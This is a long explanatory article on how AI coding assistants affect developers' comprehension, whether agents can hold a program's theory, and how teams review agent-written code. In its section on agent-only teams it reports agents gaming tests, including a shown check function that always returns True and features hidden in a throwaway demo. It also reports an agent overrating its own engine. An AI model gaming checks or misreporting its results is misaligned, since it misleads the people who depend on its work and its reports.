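|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
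| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimated times allow for differences in task, order and participants' experience. Times for code written with the model were much closer to those for self-written code than to those for unseen code, so people had learned a good deal from prompting, judging and correcting the output. They took about 22% less time per fault in self-written code than in model-assisted code, but this estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1% to 38%.

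Memory probably explains some of this gap. Participants said they found 59.3% of the faults they caught in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in code written with the model. Oertel and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate memory from comprehension. The distinction matters because memory helps only with faults introduced after you wrote the code. A mistake you made while writing it will match what you remember.

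Participants had a rough idea of how well they understood their code. Those who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per fault. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings scored their self-written and model-assisted code the same.

### Ten minutes saved, thirty seconds added

Writing the code took 24 minutes and 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the model, so the model saved about ten minutes. Looking for faults then took 30 seconds longer in the code written with the model. At that rate, a developer would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved.

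The 30 seconds do not reflect the faults that participants missed. Out of four faults, they missed on average about a third of a fault more with the model than without it. Missing the plus sign in `cancel`, for example, would cost the shop money in refunds.

The trade might also look worse in a large system. Each solution in the experiment was a single method, and even people who had never seen the code needed only about four minutes to search it. Forgetting everything about your own code would therefore have added about two minutes to your search. Learning how the shop's refunds work from scratch could take days, because they depend on the checkout, the vouchers and the payment company. Time saved on writing grows with the amount of code, but the number of ways parts of a program can affect each other may grow faster. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs, and 100 parts have 4,950. Good modules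 rule out most of these interactions, so the trade doesn't necessarily fail in large systems.

Participants looked for faults in the same session in which they had written the code. After six months, they might have forgotten the generated code completely, but they would also have forgotten much of their own, so the gap could grow or shrink.

The researchers ran the model, Qwen3-32B, on their own computers with its reasoning mode turned off. It failed on the first attempt in all ten trials when given only the description of the grade task. Five participants thought their mistakes while programming had helped them find faults later. A stronger model might give people less to correct and so less to learn from, but Oertel and colleagues add that it might also write code closer to what developers expect, which would make the code easier to understand.

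### Learning a new library

People also need to know the tools a program uses. An employee who doesn't know how the shop's payment library reports errors will struggle to debug the refund code, whoever wrote it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers still learn this kind of thing when AI helps them.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI assistant. Most were junior software engineers, and all used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The assistant could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and they had known from the start that there would be one.

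The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic's published account of the study describes the AI group's score as 17% lower. The gap was widest on debugging questions, possibly because people without AI ran into more errors, including errors in their use of Trio, and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

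The study shows that people can use AI to build something that works and learn less from doing so, a result contrary to Anthropic's commercial interest. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, notes that people treated the study as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". But the AI group wasn't slower, and a quiz on one library, taken minutes after first using it, is weak evidence of anyone's general ability.

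### Changing an existing codebase

Programmers change large programs more often than they write small ones. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students part of a sports web application with 3,818 lines of code. The students added one feature without the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, then a similar one with it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as what would happen if somebody removed a certain block.

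With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the feature in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests out of 13, up from 4.2. Their comprehension scores hardly changed, at 52% without Copilot and 48% with it. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions. Students whose test results improved more with Copilot didn't reliably improve in comprehension.

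All the students worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they got it. That should have raised their second score, although tiredness may have lowered it. The true loss of understanding could therefore be larger than the small drop suggests, or there could be none. With 15 people, the experiment could easily miss a gap of one or two points out of 15.

Alakmeh and colleagues used a bigger program, an online shop with 247 files. They asked 21 students to add user registration, which required changes to at least five files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could only search the web. Afterwards, the students sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered questions about the code. The ChatGPT group scored 0.59 out of 1 and the other group 0.62.

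The scores within each group varied too widely for this result to show that AI makes no difference. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 26 percentage points lower with ChatGPT to 20 points higher. The 17-point gap that Shen and Tamkin found is well within that range. The two experiments on existing code therefore don't contradict the studies that found a loss or add much support to them.

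For their second task, the students had to add a login feature without AI or web access. This resembled the first task, registration, so students who had understood that code had an advantage. Only three of the 21 finished, one from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group.

### When an agent does the editing

In the experiments so far, people used a chat or an assistant and often had to insert the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues tested an agent that edits files directly. They randomly gave it to half of 54 students and gave the others a chatbot limited to general advice and snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students built a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

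They then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. A model wrote the questions to fit each student's program, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Kind of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
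| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four kinds, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The gap was biggest in recognising their own code, where agent users did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is a failure of memory that a maintainer could fix by opening the file. Not knowing what code is for is more serious, and the gap there was 23 points.

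The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which matters most for maintenance. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who use an agent still learn how their website behaves without learning how its code works. If the second explanation is right, the shop's owner could know exactly what cancelling an order does and still not understand the code.

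The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game, for example by adding a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot, so nobody could have an agent do the editing. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers estimated that the agent users' better starting code raised their score by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. These estimates are uncertain because only the tool was randomised, and more capable students may both understand and extend code better. The researchers adjusted for a background quiz, but it wouldn't capture every difference in ability. An agent that writes good code can apparently make up for some of the understanding its users lose, at least on a small website.

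### The five experiments compared

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so only the two scores within each row of this table should be compared.

| Study | People | AI | What they worked on | Score with less AI | Score with more AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Qwen3-32B chat | Single methods | 88.5% | 80% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior engineers | Assistant that could write the full solution | A library new to them | 67% | 50% |
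| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | 3,818 lines of existing code | 52% | 48% (could be chance) |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 247 files of existing code | 62% | 59% (could be chance) |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent or limited chatbot, both with GPT-4.1 | A small website | 84% | 67% |

All five differences are in the same direction, and the three clear ones come from the three largest studies. The two unclear ones come from smaller studies, which were also the only experiments on existing code. Developers working on existing code have to understand a lot of code they didn't write, with or without AI, so writing one feature by hand may teach them only a small part of what the questions cover. It isn't yet possible to tell whether the sample size or the type of task explains the weaker results.

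### Who keeps their understanding?

Averages hide large differences between people who use the same tool. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they worked. Anthropic's account gives these figures for 24 of them:

| How they used the assistant | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
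| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Two of them had the assistant write their code, then asked it follow-up questions, and they got the best scores. Two people are too few to settle the question, but they are a counterexample to the claim that only writing the code yourself produces understanding. The people who asked only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who left everything to the assistant.

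Students in the Copilot experiment also differed in what they did with the code. Qiao and colleagues split them at the median comprehension score. On average, the upper half went back to look at the code after writing or inserting some about 11 times, compared with about twice for the lower half. The lower half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the upper half. So reading more of the assistant's output doesn't by itself lead to understanding, and the better students spent their time checking how the new code fitted into the program. In an earlier study of ten students, *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), stronger performers likewise used Copilot selectively, while weaker ones tended to take whole chunks of its code.

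Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who let changes through without accepting them averaged 62%. Students who sometimes put their requests in technical terms, such as naming the page element to change, also scored higher than those who pasted in the task description. But even the careful reviewers scored below the average of the chatbot group, who had written the code themselves. This somewhat supports Joshi's view that reviewing code is a poor substitute for writing it.

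Oertel and colleagues found something similar in an unplanned analysis. They measured how much of each person's final code came from the model and how much of the task description they had copied into their prompts. People with a higher share of either took longer to find faults, and those with high shares of both were especially slow. Oddly, so were people who rated themselves as more proficient with models. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

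These patterns suggest that people keep their understanding if they still do some of the thinking, such as choosing the approach, describing the change in their own words, or working out why the result is right. Pasting in the task and running the tests requires hardly any of this. Another explanation is that capable programmers work more carefully and would understand the code better anyway. The students who accepted changes file by file had also scored higher on the background quiz (71% compared with 60%). None of the five experiments assigned people a style, so they can't show that a careless user would understand more by working like a careful one.

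Alakmeh and colleagues divided their students into three types. Eight "AI-steered" students relied on AI to understand the system or plan the change, and scored 0.36 on comprehension. Ten "understanding-gated" students made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out, and scored 0.76. Three "self-sufficient" students could do everything themselves, and scored 0.73. However, the researchers used the comprehension results, including the sketches, to sort students into types, so part of the difference in scores comes from how they defined the groups. Three of the AI-steered students also had no access to AI during the first task, so their poor understanding can't have come from using it that day.

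Understanding the system was not always enough to build it. Of the ten students who made their own plans, only three finished the registration task and none finished the login task. They could sketch the system correctly but got stuck on details such as how to use the database. Four of the five AI-steered students with ChatGPT finished registration with little idea of how it worked, so a good assistant helped more with building this feature than being able to sketch the system did.

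### Students, short sessions and older models

Most of the participants were students. Professionals know more ways to check code, and they may have habits that preserve their understanding of it. They also have more reason to understand it. Qiao and colleagues asked their students only to add the features, not to understand the application, and an employee who has to deal with failed refunds would probably read the code more carefully. Experience could also reduce understanding if it makes people confident enough to skim. The maintenance experiment by Borg and colleagues did use professionals, but it tested them on other people's code.

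Every session was short, and participants were tested almost immediately afterward. Nobody has followed a developer through a year of work with an agent on one system. Over that time, the developer might come to understand the code well through hundreds of small changes, or might lose track of it altogether.

The models are also old. Only one of the five experiments used an agent that edits files directly. That agent ran on GPT-4.1, and students prompted it about six times on average for a small game. Newer agents need less help and can explain their work better. This might widen the differences between users without changing the average much, because students who want to understand the code will find it easier to do so, while others can finish with even less thought.

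The tests also took the AI away or limited it to general advice. This is the right way to measure what people know themselves, but it doesn't show how well they would explain or repair their code with an agent's help, which is how many of them will work.

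## Could coding agents hold the understanding instead of people?

An employee who can't explain the shop's refund code can ask an agent to explain it. If the agent's explanations and repairs are good enough, the shop might not need anybody who understands the code. Programmers disagree about whether this could ever work, and some think Naur showed in 1985 that it couldn't.

### Can a language model have a program theory?

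Dave Gauer (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that language models can't have a theory in the sense that Naur took from Ryle. Ryle compared having a theory to having a path, which a farmer can stroll along once he has done the digging and hauled the gravel to make it. In Gauer's view, programmers build their theories through similar labour, and the code is only what that labour leaves behind. Language models train on finished code and text, so they take in the results of other people's work without doing any of it. Gauer accepts that a model can seem to explain a program and answer questions about it, but calls this an illusion.

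The argument applies better to training than to what an agent does afterwards. To add the refund feature, an agent reads the shop's files, guesses how cancellations work, runs the tests, and revises its guess when one fails. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke sees this as evidence that agents build theories. He notes that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to test them. He often races agents to find a bug, and sometimes they win. He doesn't believe anyone could debug a million-line codebase without a theory of it.

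Agents also make working changes. If such changes require a theory of the program, agents must have one. But Goedecke sees two ways a model might make them without forming a theory of the whole program. It might match the code to similar programs in its training data and borrow a theory that is close enough. Or it might form a theory of one small part of the program, which is enough for a single change but not for many changes that build on each other.

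Logs aren't conclusive either, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents' internal states instead, using linear probes, simple formulas that try to read a property of the program from the numbers inside the model. The probes recovered properties of the program the agent was editing and predicted, with better than chance accuracy, properties of versions it hadn't written yet. This suggests that agents carry some information about a program's future versions, but a probe can't show whether an agent uses it.

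### Real understanding and useful understanding

Some people would say none of this matters, because only a human mind can have a theory. Goedecke has some sympathy for that metaphysical position, but doesn't care in practice whether an agent has a real theory or "some synthetic equivalent".

Ryle's work doesn't support Gauer's argument well. *The Concept of Mind*, which Naur drew on, attacks the assumption that intelligent behaviour needs a hidden mental act behind it. If having a theory means being able to do certain things and explain them, an agent that could do everything Naur's programmers did would have one. Gauer's worry about appearances is still useful, because an imitation of understanding may break down on questions unlike any in the training data, and the shop needs to know how far an agent's abilities extend.

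Naur's programmers could say what each part of a program stood for, justify it, and find changes that fitted the design. An agent that reads the `cancel` function can explain that the subtraction stops customers from getting the same £5 twice. It can also give a sensible reason for keeping the delivery charge, but if nobody wrote down the courier's terms, it is guessing, as a new employee would be.

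Agents can reproduce large programs. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) repeats a story from an industry retreat about a group that cloned the GNU COBOL compiler in three days, producing 70,000 lines of Rust. Naur's second compiler team needed the original programmers' advice to extend a compiler, even though they had the documentation. But copying a compiler is easier than extending one, because running the original shows what the copy should do. Fowler doesn't know how good GNU COBOL's tests are, so the clone might differ from the original in ways that nobody has noticed.

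### Starting again in every session

Even if agents can build theories, they don't keep them, which Goedecke considers the bigger problem. Each time an agent starts, it is like a team that inherits a program after all its programmers have left.

One remedy is a longer context, the text a model can take in at once, so that a single agent run could cover weeks of changes. Another is to let the agent change its own weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that it learns a codebase the way it learned English. Goedecke describes this as a dream for now, but it would let an agent spend days or weeks building its theory of the codebase instead of minutes.

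In the meantime, teams write notes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI did this for a product whose code was written entirely by agents. The team first tried one big instruction file, but it took up room that agents needed for the task and the code. It also went out of date, and agents couldn't tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, plans, past decisions and known problems. Automatic checks make sure the documents are up to date and link to each other, and one agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

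The team also had to move knowledge out of chat threads and people's heads, because an agent can use only what it can read. In the shop, that knowledge would include the courier's terms.

Naur would have doubted that such notes could ever be complete. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a program's theory is now mainly in the code. It argues that agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be outside them, and that people and machines can inspect and run code but can't inspect what a programmer remembers. This shows where an agent's theory must be if it lasts at all, but not that everything Naur's programmers knew would fit there.

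*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) treats the specification as the lasting record instead, as teams do in specification-driven development. Claude Code built a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built a correct version of itself from the same specification. So short a specification was probably enough partly because models' training covers a lot about what coding agents normally do, but it covers nothing about this shop's vouchers.

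An agent might not need to remember a theory if it can rebuild one quickly. It needs only minutes to learn a codebase that may take a person weeks. But it might rebuild the theory differently each time. One agent might decide that `amount_paid` includes vouchers, and another might later decide that it doesn't. Each could write code that makes sense on its own but conflicts with the other's.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

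Tests don't show whether an agent's change fits the program. Both ways of sending a customer £5 pass the same test, although one bypasses the shop's records. Asking the people who maintain a project is more informative. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a person would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

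Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a newer and harder test. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The prompts leave out details a good contributor would work out, such as which existing functions to reuse. Some grading criteria are blocking, which means, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, that a maintainer would not accept a change that failed them. A change that fails any of these scores zero, and other changes get a weighted score.

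Several criteria measure what Cognition calls thoroughness. For instance, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough agent fixes both. An agent that corrects the voucher mistake in `cancel` should check whether the shop's code for handling returns of damaged goods contains the same mistake. Recognizing such a repeated bug is close to what Naur meant by seeing that two situations are alike.

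At the launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. These scores don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Since a blocked change scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, the share of changes that clear every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the score, which for Fable 5.2 means about half or more.

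Cheaper models are much further behind. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, down from 44.2% on the previous version of the test, where Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%. The new tasks are larger and the criteria stricter, which lowered Kimi K3's score far more than Opus 5.5's. The standard may also be higher than the one human contributors had to meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the developers' original proposal, and checking often found edge cases the developers had missed. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it isn't neutral.

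### Agents that build on their own work

An agent that maintains the shop's software for a year will mostly work on code that agents wrote earlier. Most benchmarks don't test this, because each task starts from code that people wrote. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The task and tests stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the starting code.

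Agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work than when they started from the developers' code, and it was lower in all ten combinations of coding system and model. The gap grew to 14 points when success also required passing the tests from earlier changes. One agent made a mistake in handling lines of text and reused the faulty logic in its next task, which it had solved when it started from the developers' code.

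Nearly all of the larger gap came from mistakes already in the code the agents started from. Two thirds of the agents' own starting versions failed some earlier test, and an agent that started from one of these passed every test only 1.9% of the time. But when its earlier code passed all the tests and hadn't already solved the next task by accident, the agent did about as well as on the developers' code (an estimated 2.7 points better, with a plausible range from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). Pan and colleagues conclude that the agents' code isn't harder for later agents to work with, as long as it is correct.

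The 1.9% figure makes agents look worse than they are, because the agents never saw the failing tests and weren't asked to repair old mistakes. A team that keeps its tests in the project would see the failures and could tell an agent to fix them. Still, each test checked something the instructions required, so the agents had missed requirements they were given. A real software team also has requirements that nobody has written a test for.

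The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and went through only three changes. Results from longer sequences look worse. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a test in which agents worked through 98 milestones, building on their own code, and their pass rate fell from 80% to 38%. The later milestones may have been harder, a problem that Pan and colleagues' paired design avoids. *SWE-CI* (2026) also reports that the best models struggled to sustain code quality over a long series of changes. Both papers date from March, and models have improved since. But this pattern is what we would expect if agents form the small, local theories that Goedecke described.

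### Teams that leave the code to agents

A few companies have tried running a product this way. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes began with an empty project in late August 2025 and banned itself from writing code. Agents wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the tools. Five months later the project had about a million lines of code, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing.

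The engineers still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and checked whether the product worked. Checking became the bottleneck, so they enabled agents to start the application, click through it in a browser and read its logs. When an agent got stuck, they worked out which tool, rule or document was missing and had the agent add it.

The code also got worse over time because agents copied bad patterns already in it. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. Later they wrote down general rules and had agents look for violations in the background and propose fixes, most of which take less than a minute to review. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how coherent the architecture will stay over several years.

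The security company StrongDM went further. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, sets out a rule that people must neither write nor review code. The team soon found that agents took shortcuts to pass narrow tests. In the shop, such a shortcut might look like this:

```python
def refund_is_correct(order):
    return True
```

Any test that relies on this function will pass, whatever the customer gets back. Agents can also satisfy tests in less obvious ways. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to build a library, code for other programs to use. When they had access to the tests, they put the features being tested into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. When they didn't have access, they built too little of the library.

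StrongDM's solution was to write scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish, often stored outside the codebase. In the shop, for example, a customer might pay £40 by card and £10 by voucher, cancel, and expect each amount to be refunded to its original source. A model judges what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The agents also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

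*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an aggressive outside testing team. Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and saw working demos. The software managed people's access to other services, and Willison notes that security software is the last thing you would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison calculates as $20,000 a month. Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

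People involved in the projects wrote both accounts, OpenAI sells the agent that its team used, and neither company reports how many bugs reached users. The accounts still show that a small team can produce working software without reading most of the code, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody needs to understand it. OpenAI's engineers decided how the parts of their system could depend on each other and which rules every part had to follow, so they had a theory of the system, though not a detailed one.

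Goedecke thinks that such a theory can be enough, since no programmer understands everything down to the operating system and the processor. His own work shows how much a person's theory can still contribute. After a quick look, he rejects about 80% of what agents produce because it doesn't fit his picture of the system, and he ends up using about 10%. OpenAI's team tries to put such judgment into documents and automatic checks. *Harness Engineering*, a response on Martin Fowler's website to the team's report, doubts that these can capture all of it and recommends directing people's attention to where it matters most.

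### Does code quality matter if only agents read the code?

If a company does reach the point where nobody reads its code, as in the future Seemann imagines, some rules of good programming might no longer be useful. For instance, an agent can search every file in seconds, so copies of the refund calculation should cause it fewer problems than they cause people.

Agents still miss copies, though, which is why FrontierCode has criteria about fixing every instance of a bug. Other kinds of order may matter more to agents than to people, because an agent is always a newcomer to the code. Lopopolo's team didn't mind if the code didn't suit human taste, as long as it was correct and future agents could work with it. But they ended up with a stricter design than most small teams would choose. Each business area has six layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and code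 may depend on other layers in only one direction. A program rejects any change that breaks this rule, with an error message that includes instructions for the agent to fix it.

### Chess engines in 17 languages

The chess experiment by Acher and Jézéquel gives some evidence on whether the choice of language affects agents. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 34 chess engines, 29 of them from scratch for the main comparison. Chess suits this kind of study because engines written in different languages can play the same opponents. Researchers can also easily check whether an engine implements the rules correctly, by comparing the number of move sequences it finds from certain positions with published counts.

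The working engines included ones in LaTeX, which typesets documents, and CSS, which styles web pages. For several of the languages, Acher and Jézéquel found no earlier open-source engine of comparable scope, so the agents had no obvious original to copy.

To compare the engines' strength, they used Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

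1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. This gives 0.5 for equal players, 0.24 for a player rated 200 points lower, and about 0.003 for one rated 1,000 points lower.

Only mainstream compiled languages reached the top band of 1,900 to 2,100 points. Engines written in the specialised, old and deliberately awkward languages were hundreds or thousands of points weaker. Each also took about 25 to 50 prompts, over 40% of them for debugging, while a typical first engine in a mainstream language took a handful.

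In the worst case, an agent overrated its own engine by 1,078 points, so the engine would score about one point in 500 games against an opponent that the agent considered its equal. Acher and Jézéquel blame the agents' tests, which used too few games and gave the engines too little time to choose moves. If two equal engines play ten games without draws, the estimate of their rating difference is uncertain by roughly 250 points in either direction. But too few games should produce underestimates as well as overestimates, so the short time must also have contributed, or the agents must have kept versions that did well in the tests by luck.

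These errors affected the engines themselves, because agents used the ratings to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop. As a result, the agents tended to stop too early. An agent that misjudges its own software this badly can't yet replace a person who knows how well it works, although in this case better tests were enough to get accurate ratings.

The experiment can't rank the languages. Acher and Jézéquel list six other factors that they couldn't separate from the choice of language:

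- how well the model knew the language
- chance differences between sessions
- the computer that the engine ran on
- the budget
- how the agent measured its engine's strength
- which chess features the agent chose to build, since these varied with the language

There were fewer than two engines per language on average. A weak engine in APL, an old language that uses special symbols, could mean that APL is bad for chess, that models have seen little APL, or that the session went badly. Chess also rewards speed, because a faster engine can look further ahead. A refund needs almost no computing in any language, so the shop would learn more from the differences in cost than in strength.

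### Languages designed for agents

If the choice of language affects how well agents work, somebody could design a language for them. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) expects this to happen. Many existing languages let programmers write less code, for example by leaving out types. Now that writing code takes little effort and there is more of it to understand, Ronacher thinks longer code is worthwhile if it is less ambiguous.

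Agents often have only a few files in view and find everything else by searching for text. Ronacher has therefore found that they do better when a name shows where a function comes from, as in the language Go. They struggle when the same function has several names, and with macros, which are pieces of code that generate other code. Ronacher also wants functions to declare what they rely on. In a language like the one Ronacher sketches, the shop's function might begin like this:

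```text
fn cancel(order: Order) -> Order
    needs { payments, time }
```

The second line shows that cancelling an order involves the payment company and the clock. An agent writing a test could infer from this that it has to supply a fake version of each. If an agent made another function send money, a formatting tool would add `payments` to that function's declaration, and a reviewer would see the new word in the diff.

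Most of these features would also help people, and Ronacher wants them to. People will still review some of the code, and even when they don't, a user who can't program should be able to find out what it will do.

Anders Hejlsberg's objection that new languages start at a disadvantage applies here. Ronacher agrees that agents do dramatically better in languages that are common in their training data, but thinks other factors matter too. Swift is common in that data, yet agents struggle with Apple's tools for building apps. They manage passably in Zig, which is less common, if somebody points them to the right documentation. A new language also needs fewer ready-made libraries than it used to, because agents can translate existing ones. Ronacher bases this on experience and gives no measurements, but points out that researchers could easily count the edits and attempts agents need in each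 language.

Universities, meanwhile, have to decide what to teach. In *RFC*, a 2026 proposal for rebuilding Brown University's course on programming languages, Shriram Krishnamurthi asks whether students would still need the course if AI generated all code. Until now, such courses have covered programs that people write, and topics such as syntax and the pros and cons of types. Generated code clearly creates more work for formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs, and it changes much of software engineering. What remains for the study of languages themselves is less clear, but Krishnamurthi concludes that students still need the course.

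Much like Keles, Krishnamurthi starts from the idea that even a perfect AI is free to make every decision the request leaves open. A programming language can settle some of these decisions in advance, whoever reads the code. For instance, making the shop's `send` function private restricts an agent even if the prompt never mentions refund records.

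## How can people review code they did not write?

A programming language can stop an agent from calling a private function, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the rest of the agent's code, and they may not have time to read it. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, carefully reviewing a 50,000-line change would take 125 hours, or about three full working weeks. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a change of that size, which an agent produced for one non-critical feature that had looked simple. The developer would have shipped it unread in a side project, but not in a product where it might cause an outage.

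### More changes than reviewers can read

Most changes are much shorter, but there are too many of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. AI-written changes were also longer, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for the others, though 66 lines still take only about ten minutes to read at 400 lines an hour.

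Reviewers coped partly by looking less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Someone who approves without comment may still have read the code. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%.

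A study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. But these measures only count faults that somebody noticed. If a reviewer approves a change that refunds vouchers as cash, nobody will reverse it until someone notices the missing money. The study therefore can't show how many faults reviewers missed. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, even people who had just written the code with a model missed about one in five planted faults.

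In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers considered low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% considered them a major one.

### Reading only the risky parts

A reviewer can save a lot of time by choosing what to read. The developer at threedots.tech often doesn't read presentation code, such as the layout of a web page, as long as the result looks right and works. The project's layered design makes this safer because it separates presentation from critical code. If a tenth of a 50,000-line change is critical, reading only that part at 400 lines an hour takes 12.5 hours instead of 125. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also thought that prioritising what reviewers look at could leave them more attention for important, high-level concerns.

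In the shop, the critical code would include the `Refunds` class and anything that changes payment records. The reviewer should also read the interfaces between parts, because they are short and can reveal a lot. Suppose an agent changes the first of these lines into the second:

```python
def cancel(order_id): ...
def cancel(order_id, refund_amount): ...
```

The reviewer should ask where `refund_amount` comes from. If it comes from the customer's web browser, the customer can change it and choose their own refund. In that case, the agent has moved a decision about money into the presentation code, which nobody planned to review.

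To use this method, a person has to know which parts of the system are risky and how other parts can affect them. It fails when a change to an apparently harmless part, such as how the checkout fills in `amount_paid`, has consequences elsewhere. An experienced employee might know to check that code, but a new one probably wouldn't. Large changes make this worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that a change's size and its spread across files affect how well reviewers find faults.

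### Tests as tables of cases

Another option is to read only the tests. But then, as threedots.tech warns, you have to "pray" that the agent didn't miss any edge cases. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also make the same mistake in both. For example, if it wrongly treats vouchers as refundable in cash, its test will check for a cash refund, and the test will pass.

Matteo Vaccari's answer, which Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises, starts from the idea that developers become the customers of an AI that writes code for them. The main contract between them should therefore be customer tests, which describe what the software does for its users. Vaccari would put that contract in data rather than in test code, partly because agents are then less likely to change it unexpectedly. For refunds, the data could look like this:

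| Paid by card | Paid by voucher | Already refunded to card | Back to card | Back as voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £0 | £0 | £50 | £0 |
| £50 | £0 | £5 | £45 | £0 |
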